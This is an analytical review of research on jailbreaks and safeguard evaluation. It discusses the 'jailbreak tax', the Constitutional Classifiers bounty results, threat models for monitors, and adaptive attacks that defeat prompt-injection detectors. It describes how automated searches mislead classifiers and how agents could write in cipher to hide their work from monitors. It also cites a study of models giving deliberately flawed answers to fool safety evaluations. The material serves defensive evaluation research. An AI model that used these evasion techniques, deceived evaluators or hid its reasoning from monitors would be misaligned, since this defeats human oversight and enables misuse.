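In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) got around this by making models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of harder competition problems. They instructed some models not to answer questions on one of these subjects and trained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safeguards would make it refuse. They also made a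 version about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone did not confuse the model.

They then used eight jailbreaks to get the refused questions answered. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost,

$$\text{tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_J}{U_0},$$

where $U_0$ is the accuracy without any refusal training or jailbreak, and $U_J$ is the accuracy on the questions that the jailbroken model answered. Refused questions do not count towards $U_J$, so an attack can have a low tax and still rarely work.

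The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers lowered accuracy very little, as did countermanding the instruction to refuse, which shows that the refusals themselves had not damaged the model. On the reworded problems, PAIR and a related attack got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, while jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by as much as 26%. How often a jailbreak got an answer was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

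Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether more capable models lose less. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the tax was about as high in the larger models. In 2025, this could have modestly reassured a developer that the disguises needed to get past safeguards would also spoil many of the answers.

### A constraint that weakened within a year

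*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something different in Anthropic's models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and also ran Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the jailbreaks used ciphers. The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks covering biological knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

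The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and the average accuracy under all 28.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 with thinking, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6 with thinking, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
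| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with thinking lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models lose less accuracy partly because they can read ciphers that weaker ones cannot. In a sample of transcripts, models did much better on the questions they managed to decode.

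The two studies are not directly comparable, because they used different models, questions and jailbreaks. PAIR rewrites a question, and even a more capable model can't recover a detail that the rewriting has removed. A cipher keeps every detail, so the drop in answer quality depends on how well the model decodes it. Still, the newer results show that a drop measured on one model may not hold for the next. A new detector doesn't change whether a malicious program still runs, since that depends on the program and the computer. But whether a disguised request still works depends on the model that reads it, so upgrading the guarded model can make a harmless evasion useful to the attacker even if the monitor stays the same. Testers who discount attacks because the answers were poor need to repeat the test for each new model.

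Averaging over 28 jailbreaks also obscures the attacks that matter most, because most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses an automated search to find text that misleads the classifier while leaving the question itself unchanged. Opus 4.6 with thinking lost just 2% of its accuracy under this attack. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got 92% to 100% of them past the classifier, depending on the model. One elaborate cipher got past the classifier in 52% to 92% of cases, but it reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Versions of the Boundary Point attack that lowered the classifier's score further did not make the answers any worse.

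Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

### Where the loss persists

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that require reasoning than on tasks that mainly require knowledge. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The pattern is suggestive at best, since it rests on only five benchmarks. For Opus 4.6 with thinking, about two thirds of the remaining loss came from CloningScenarios, where accuracy fell by about a quarter. That benchmark needs several steps of reasoning, but its questions are also very long, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, so length may explain as much of the loss as reasoning does.

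The loss was larger still when the model worked as an agent. Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks and let it use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The reduction was only 1.7% for one simple cipher but 75.6% for an attack based on many examples. Boundary Point Jailbreaking also lowered the score more here than on single questions. The researchers attribute this to a clash between the jailbreak and the task instructions, which an attacker could probably fix.

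For the ciphers, part of the difficulty was staying hidden. If an agent decodes its instructions once and then works in plain language, a monitor can easily read the transcript, so the researchers told the agent to keep writing in cipher, including in its instructions to the copies. It did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and a real monitor would probably have flagged the rest. Guo and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, had found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. An agent that tried to disguise its own reasoning from a monitor might also reason less well. But the 40% comes from one early attempt at adapting these attacks to agents, and better adaptations or better models could reduce it.

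### The limits of harmless questions

A jailbroken model may do worse on harmful tasks than on harmless ones, although both studies assume it does about equally well. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain deliberate, subtle errors. These answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tried, although probes on the models' activations could detect them. A model that does this on questions about weapons would still answer harmless biology questions correctly, so a test on harmless questions would overestimate how useful the model is to an attacker.

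Multiple-choice accuracy understates how much of its ability a model loses, because a model that understood nothing would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On WMDP Bio, Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy but nearly half of its accuracy above guessing. The options also give the model hints that a real attacker could not supply, and choosing the right step from a list is easier than writing a complete procedure. On the other hand, attackers can ask follow-up questions and have errors corrected, which these tests do not allow.

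Testing on harmful tasks directly would avoid some of these problems. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training, for comparison. They also suggest using tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity. Anthropic's testers do something similar when they grade the answers an attacker gets against those of an unguarded model. Even then, a good answer may add little to what the attacker could have found with an internet search.

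### When a weak answer is enough

How good an answer has to be depends on who wants it and why. A scammer can use a clumsy phishing message because some recipients will fall for it anyway. Someone following a long laboratory procedure may fail because of a single wrong step. An expert might notice and correct the error, so the flawed answer would still save time, but a beginner would not notice it.

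Attackers can also try again. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. At the 9% usable rate of the invented test, 25 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of at least one usable answer, unless the provider banned the account first.

The attacker still has to recognise a usable answer. Someone who wants malicious code can run each version and keep the one that works, but a laboratory procedure is usually harder to test. In the invented test, someone seeking a procedure would have 40 answers, nine of them usable, and no easy way to tell which.

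## What must a threat model state before a robustness figure can be read?

A threat model must state the test conditions, because the same monitor can have different attack success rates under different conditions. Attackers will probably do better if testers tell them which of their answers are usable, information that most real attackers would lack. The success rate also depends on how long attackers may keep trying, how much they know about the monitor, and how much harmless traffic the monitor may refuse. Without these details, a success rate of 5% could describe a weak monitor that amateurs attacked for an afternoon or a strong one that specialists attacked for a month.

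### Official guidance

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Against systems that only classify or predict, an attacker may aim to disrupt the service, force wrong outputs or extract private information. For generative systems the taxonomy adds misuse, which includes getting around a developer's restrictions on harmful use. An attack on a chatbot's monitor fits two of these categories, because the attacker forces a wrong output from a classifier to misuse the model behind it.

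These categories describe attacks, but a test description also needs to state how long the attacker tried, what counted as success and how many harmless requests the monitor flagged. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closer to a full description. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and preferably also which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Developers then list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and explain why all this is sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in.

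One of the institute's sample requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Read literally, the requirement is violated if anyone succeeds even once, so it is of little use until the developer says which users and how much effort it covers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives such details for an imaginary developer. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way.

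### Goal, knowledge and access

The attacker's goal determines which successes matter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on people with a basic scientific or technical background who want to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on most questions in a domain and leave the answers detailed and correct. In a test designed around this goal, an attacker who gets one dangerous answer and then fails on the rest counts as having failed, even though one answer could be enough for an attacker with a different goal. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

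A threat model must also state what the attacker knows about the defence. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything between full knowledge and almost none, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. They explain that researchers study attackers with full knowledge mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. How strong an attacker to assume is disputed, but readers can allow for the assumption only if the testers report it.

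An attacker's knowledge and access can make a large difference. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave government testers in the United States and Britain details of the safeguards' design, a list of known vulnerabilities, the specific requests that the classifiers should block, unprotected versions of the model, and the classifiers' scores as they worked. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of them with an automated system that repeatedly improved a less effective attack. The AI Security Institute also credits its access to non-public tools and safeguard details with helping.

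A threat model should state what feedback attackers get about the monitor and about the quality of the answers they obtain. Feedback about the monitor may be a score, a flag, or only the final output. Government testers who see classifier scores get far more of this feedback than a customer does. Automatic grading in a contest gives participants far more feedback about answer quality than a real attacker gets, because a real attacker can often check an answer only by trying to follow it.

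A threat model must be equally precise about which inputs the attacker may write. "Access to the model" can include images, files, earlier turns of the conversation or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In a public test of Anthropic's classifiers, some of the most successful participants used the system prompt in their attacks, which customers of a finished chat product could not do because they cannot edit it.

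### Budgets and bans

Testers can measure an attacker's budget in queries, hours or money, but none of these converts neatly into the others. An automated search may send a hundred thousand queries overnight, whereas a skilled person may think for a week and send fifty. Money can pay for the search, the person's time, or a jailbreak that somebody else has found. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore keeps testing after release and lets its testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks with as much money as a novice might have.

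Clymer and colleagues would have each tester produce a curve that shows how many harmful requests the tester has fulfilled after a given number of hours. This is more informative than one success rate because it shows what an attacker who gives up early would get. They then use the curves to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose that an attacker needs answers to $r$ requests and could use $Q$ of them per day without safeguards, and that getting around the safeguards takes an extra $E(r)$ days. If $p(t)$ is the chance of causing the harm after $t$ days of work, then

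$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q).$$

For example, an attacker making 50 requests at five a day would need ten days without safeguards. If evading safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 40 days. Experts then have to estimate how many attackers would persist that long. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It also fits some threats badly, because an attacker who needs only a few answers may finish before a developer can respond.

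Attackers who trigger many flags may lose their accounts, which can rule out attacks that look strong in testing. Suppose an automated search needs 10,000 queries, the monitor flags half of them, and the provider bans an account after 20 flags. The attacker would need 250 accounts. Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans could run the same search from one account, which would make the attack look easier than it is.

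Actually banning testers would waste their time and make the results erratic. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends testing components such as bans separately and combining the results. In the version by Clymer and colleagues, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their record. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the measured time to account for illegal methods that the team can't try.

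### Success and false positives

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), Anthropic uses a rubric to decide whether an attack has succeeded. A model without safeguards answers each forbidden question several times, and a language model compiles a rubric of the important details those answers tend to contain. A grading model then counts how many of these details appear in the attacker's answer. The answer passes if it scores at least half the unguarded model's average. That fraction and the number of questions an attack must pass are both choices, so they need to appear next to the result. Rubric grading also has weaknesses beyond the ordinary mistakes of automated judges. It favors long answers, which include some of the listed details by accident, and it has trouble separating harmless background knowledge from the instructions an attacker would need.

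The last item is the monitor's false positive rate, for the same version and the same threshold that the attackers faced.

### The same items for three adversaries

For users, strangers who plant text in documents, and the monitored agent itself, most of the entries in a threat model are different.

| Item | User seeking harmful help | Stranger who plants text | Monitored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
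| Goal | A usable answer | An action by someone else's agent | An action its developer would block |
| Knowledge of the defence | Public descriptions, shared jailbreaks | Often little, even about which agent will read the text | Whatever its training, instructions and files contain |
| Feedback | Answers and refusals | Often none | Tool results, and possibly a blocked action |
| May write | Messages and files | A web page, email or file | Actions and reasoning text |
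| Budget | Queries, hours and money | The number of documents and targets | Steps in a task, possibly across many copies |
| If caught | A banned account | A blocked sender or deleted page | Shutdown, investigation or retraining |
| Success | The answer is good enough to use | The agent does what the stranger wanted | The action is completed without a flag |
| False positives measured on | Ordinary conversations | Ordinary documents and tool results | Ordinary agent runs |

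A test designed for one adversary can be badly wrong for another. Automated attacks that improve a prompt over hundreds of tries are a realistic test for a persistent user. A stranger who sends one email to an unknown agent can't refine the attack against that agent, but could practise on a similar one first. The stranger could also send the email to thousands of people, in which case a success rate of 1% per email may be enough.

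An agent might have only one chance before its developer investigates, so its success rate on a first attempt matters more than its best result in a hundred. It is also harder to establish what the agent knows, because a developer may not remember all the information about the monitor that entered the training data. Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that whether the agent knew about the monitoring affected detection more than how much information the monitor had.

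### The first Constitutional Classifiers test

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet while one classifier checked its prompts and another checked its answers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks. Participants had to find a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

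The participants knew how the system was built and could use any prompting technique. For most of the two-month programme, they could revise a submission once after learning which of its answers had passed. The maximum reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on activity logs calibrated against the hours participants reported. This method may have made the estimate too high.

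None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six. At the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports combined. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest.

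Many of the best-scoring reports seem to have exploited the rubric. Some participants reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. In that respect, the test may have overstated what attackers could get.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report, which is reasonable if the question is how well the classifier recognises harmful text. For a claim about the whole system, it should count as a successful attack until the fault is fixed, because an attacker benefits whichever component fails.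 A threat model therefore also needs to specify whether the test covers the classifier alone or the whole system.

The false positive rate most affects how this result should be read. The system in this test refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The paper's abstract also reports an increase in refusals of only 0.38 percentage points, but that figure belongs to a later version, which blocked more than 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The participants had worked on the earlier version, so "over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" and "0.38% more refusals" describe different systems.

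The result does support the narrower claim that, with limited feedback and a moderate reward, a fairly large group of motivated people failed to find one strategy that got half-detailed answers to all ten questions from a very strict system. This was real progress, since universal jailbreaks for unguarded models were easy to find at the time. But the result doesn't provide a robustness figure for a system that customers would tolerate, or show that an attacker who wanted an answer to one particular question would fail.

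### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened another version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* post (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the strategy for some of the other questions.

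Anthropic names two conditions that made the demonstration easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses in the classifiers. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of grading on the sixth question alone. Anthropic also changed the incentives on the third day by announcing prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

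The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic estimates that its failures changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. The pass marks varied more in strictness. On one question, a participant needed 4 points to pass, which was 42% of the unguarded model's average of 9.6. On another, the pass mark was also 4, but the unguarded average was 4.4, so a participant needed 91% of it. Passing all eight questions therefore meant meeting some fairly lenient standards and a strict one.

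The total hours are a poor guide to how long a single attacker needs to work. The four successful participants in the demonstration took 50 hours on average, and the fastest took an estimated 33. In the earlier programme, 183 active participants worked a total of 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each. Some surely worked much longer, but many must have stopped well short of the 33 hours that the fastest success in the demonstration took. A thousand people trying for three hours each are a weaker test than 60 people trying for 50 hours each, although both groups work 3,000 hours in total.

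It would be easy to conclude that the second system was weaker because it fell and the first did not. Chance could explain the difference. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demonstration, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28.$$

The calculation treats all hours as equal, which they are not, but it shows how little separates no universal jailbreaks from one.

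The demonstration shows that skilled people with good feedback could find a universal jailbreak for that system within a week. Anthropic warns against applying the results directly to the classifiers it later deployed, which were smaller and had a lower target false-positive rate. Those differences could make the deployed system less robust than the demonstration suggests, but bans and quick fixes would make it harder to attack.

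### Constitutional Classifiers++

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had tested four systems in similar bounty programmes. The first was a version of the older design, and the other three used exchange classifiers, which assess each answer together with its prompt. Participants again had to find one strategy for a set of questions, now eight. The pass mark was still half the unguarded score, and an attack that passed more than five questions counted as a high-risk finding.

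| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The refusal rates are low enough for commercial use, unlike those in the first test. The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many findings per query as the older design while refusing less traffic, so its better result did not come from extra false alarms.

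There are very few findings, however. Suppose that the older design and the exchange classifier were equally weak, so that each finding was equally likely to come from any query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. Of the 15 findings, one would expect about 3.7 to fall on it. The chance that two or fewer would do so is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^k \, 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25.$$

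Two equally weak systems would therefore produce a gap at least this favourable to the newer one about a quarter of the time. The same calculation for the final system, with one of 14 findings, gives about 15%. Neither comparison is strong evidence by itself.

The three newer systems together had eight findings in 993,000 queries. If they were as weak as the older design, the chance of so few findings would be about 4%. This is better evidence that checking answers together with their prompts helps, although it combines three different systems, and the choice to combine them was made after the results were known.

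These calculations assume that the findings are independent, which they probably aren't. One person with a good idea may submit several variants of it, so 15 findings may contain less information than 15 separate discoveries. The conditions also changed between programmes. The older design protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues do not think this mattered much. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so the later systems' low rates are somewhat more impressive.

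Queries are also an imperfect measure of attack effort. The researchers chose them because the programmes differed in size, and they excluded participants whose queries the classifiers rarely refused, since those people may have been using the free access for something else. But a participant who automates an attack can add 50,000 queries in a day, which lowers the rate of findings without making the system any safer. Comparing the hours taken to reach each system's fastest finding has a different problem. The only high-risk finding against the final system took 30 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that every other system's fastest finding took less time. But when one system has 13 findings and another has only one, the fastest of the 13 will usually be quicker, even if both systems are equally hard to attack.

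The test of success also matters, because it differs between systems. Four of the 13 findings against the older design passed all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. One of the two against the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter test for the two-stage system, reporting that no attack answered every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. For the final system they return to half the detail, and no participant reached it on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours. That is encouraging, but if such attacks turned up once every 580 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

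Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much two attacks that evaded the older design reduced the model's accuracy. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. These drops gave the researchers little reassurance, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that others might reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed this on newer models.

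The bounty programme's results also depended on who took part. The two-stage system's classifiers withstood the participants' 569,000 queries by the stricter standard, but a few more skilled testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The published result for the final system comes from the bounty programme, so it supports the claim that participants of that kind, with that much time and those rewards, found one high-risk attack and no universal one, while the system refused about one live query in 2,000.

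## When do tests make a monitor look more robust than it is?

Testers can only measure the attacks they try. Write $T$ for the attacks in a test and $R$ for every attack that a real attacker could carry out. If all the attacks in $T$ are also in $R$, then

$$\max_{a \in T} \text{success}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in R} \text{success}(a).$$

The most successful attack in the test then sets a lower bound on what the best real attack would achieve. That bound can be far below the true value, as it was for Anthropic's two-stage system, which withstood a bounty programme before a few testers with more skill broke it.

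### Old attacks

Public collections of jailbreaks are easy to reuse and let researchers compare monitors, but they go out of date. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that the prompts in these collections worked against some earlier model at the time of publication. Since then, developers have had the chance to train on them, and attackers have had time to come up with new ones.

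Old attacks can succeed far less often than newer ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts that encoded a harmful request, split it up or wrapped it in a template succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. TAP, an automated search in which a language model keeps revising its prompts in response to the answers, succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5. The study attacked the models' own refusals rather than a separate monitor, but testing a monitor only with well-known disguises could likewise overstate its robustness.

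*DARWIN* (2026) shows how quickly a monitor's test results can become outdated. The method trains an attacker together with a guardrail, a classifier that screens a chatbot's traffic. The attacker adds strategies to a pool during training, and the researchers save versions of both the attacker and the guardrail along the way. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail saved when the pool held only 50. Later guardrails did better, even against kinds of attack absent from training, which succeeded 54% of the time against the 50-strategy guardrail but 26% of the time against the 200-strategy one.

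Standard benchmarks made DARWIN's guardrail look more robust than it was against unfamiliar attacks. It caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, but only about three-quarters of unfamiliar attacks.

### Prompts close to the training data

Even a test set that is new to the testers may overlap with the monitor's training data, because developers train on published jailbreaks. Young (2025) tried to measure how much this matters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The study tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets. Young wrote the other 145, most of them harmful requests presented as ordinary business or research. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the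 new ones.

Part of the drop that Young reports for other models comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has 500 harmless prompts, but the new set has only ten. A guardrail that calls nearly everything safe gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the public set even if it is equally bad at recognising harm in both. The study's totals give enough detail to separate out the harmful prompts. The ranges in the last two columns below allow for any possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

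| Guardrail model | Right on public prompts | Right on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But LlamaGuard's 26-point drop disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it caught about a fifth of them in both sets. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B best because it had the smallest drop. But a monitor can also have a small drop because it performed poorly from the start. Granite caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and correctly classified only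 65.7% of the harmless ones.

It is also unclear why Qwen3Guard did so much worse. The public prompts may have been in its training data, or it may have learned their style, and Young acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish these explanations. The public prompts also tend to ask for harm openly, which makes them easier than the new ones regardless of novelty. One of the new prompts asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving away access or information). The annotators largely agreed on the labels, but many services would want to answer such a question, and whether a guardrail should block it depends on the operator's policy. A cleaner experiment would vary novelty and disguise separately, for instance by adding new requests that are as blunt as the public ones.

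The sample is also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points on the new prompts, and Young may have favoured kinds of attack that seemed likely to work. Other choices probably made the guardrails look better than they are. Every test was a single message in English, which left out attacks that build up over a conversation or switch language. The result is good evidence that a score on public prompts can be very misleading, but only weak evidence of how often any of these models would fail in use.

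### Attacks that ignore the defence

Adaptive attacks are designed against the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model researchers have largely stopped using them. They trace this to image recognition, where simple algorithms fooled classifiers more reliably than any person could. In most other areas of computer security, the best attacks come from people, who use software to help. Researchers then tested language model defences as they had tested image classifiers, by running a standard attack program, often without adjusting it to the defence. These programs work much less well on text, so many defences passed.

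To find out how much this mattered, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. They used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and attacks written by people. The table gives the highest success rate they report for an automated attack.

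| Defence | How it works | Success of automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
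| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors of planted instructions | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector of planted instructions | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from following a test instruction | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

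Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with planted instructions, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences at the top of the table and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly followed each original paper's evaluation and so used different tasks. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

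Of the defences tested, the four stand-alone detectors are the most like the monitors that companies put around chatbots and agents. Three are small language models that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the planted task, so these rates exclude text that passed the detector but had no effect. Many of the successful texts looked like routine workplace notices and contained nothing obviously hostile. The detectors already had higher false positive rates than the other defences, and the researchers conclude that flagging such texts would produce many more false positives.

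The automated search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, which real attackers rarely get. The figures therefore apply to attackers who get plenty of feedback or can practise on a copy of the detector, which is possible for the three that anyone can download. Participants in the researchers' attack contest also produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The study does not show how often a single email from a stranger would succeed.

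The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how the defence works and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 from a vulnerable subset, so the 50.0% probably overstates how often adaptive attacks would succeed on the full set.

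Defences that rely on a model's activations have the same problem. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes work by Bailey and colleagues, who used gradients to find inputs that produced a harmful answer but kept the activations close to those of harmless text. It also cites Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to the attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers and succeeded every time.

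Schwinn and Geisler's attack on Circuit Breakers changes embeddings, which users of a hosted chatbot cannot do, so it does not threaten one. But the original evaluation allowed the same access and still found the defence robust, so its search for attacks was too weak even under its own rules. Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers every time using ordinary text, so in this case the unrealistic attack was a correct sign of a weakness that users could exploit.

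### Small budgets

Some of the best-known attacks need so many queries that testers stop them early. According to Nasr and colleagues, standard GCG uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find one 20-token string. A tester who stops after a few thousand queries has completed only a few of those steps.

Cheaper attacks also need enough attempts. Suppose that an attack has a 1% chance of working each time. A tester who tries it 100 times has a

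$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

chance of seeing no success at all and might well report a rate of zero. An attacker who can try it 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Young sent each prompt to each guardrail once, so that study gives no information about persistence. A larger budget also made Alfano and colleagues' automated attacker much more successful. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the last figure is only the point where the testers stopped paying.

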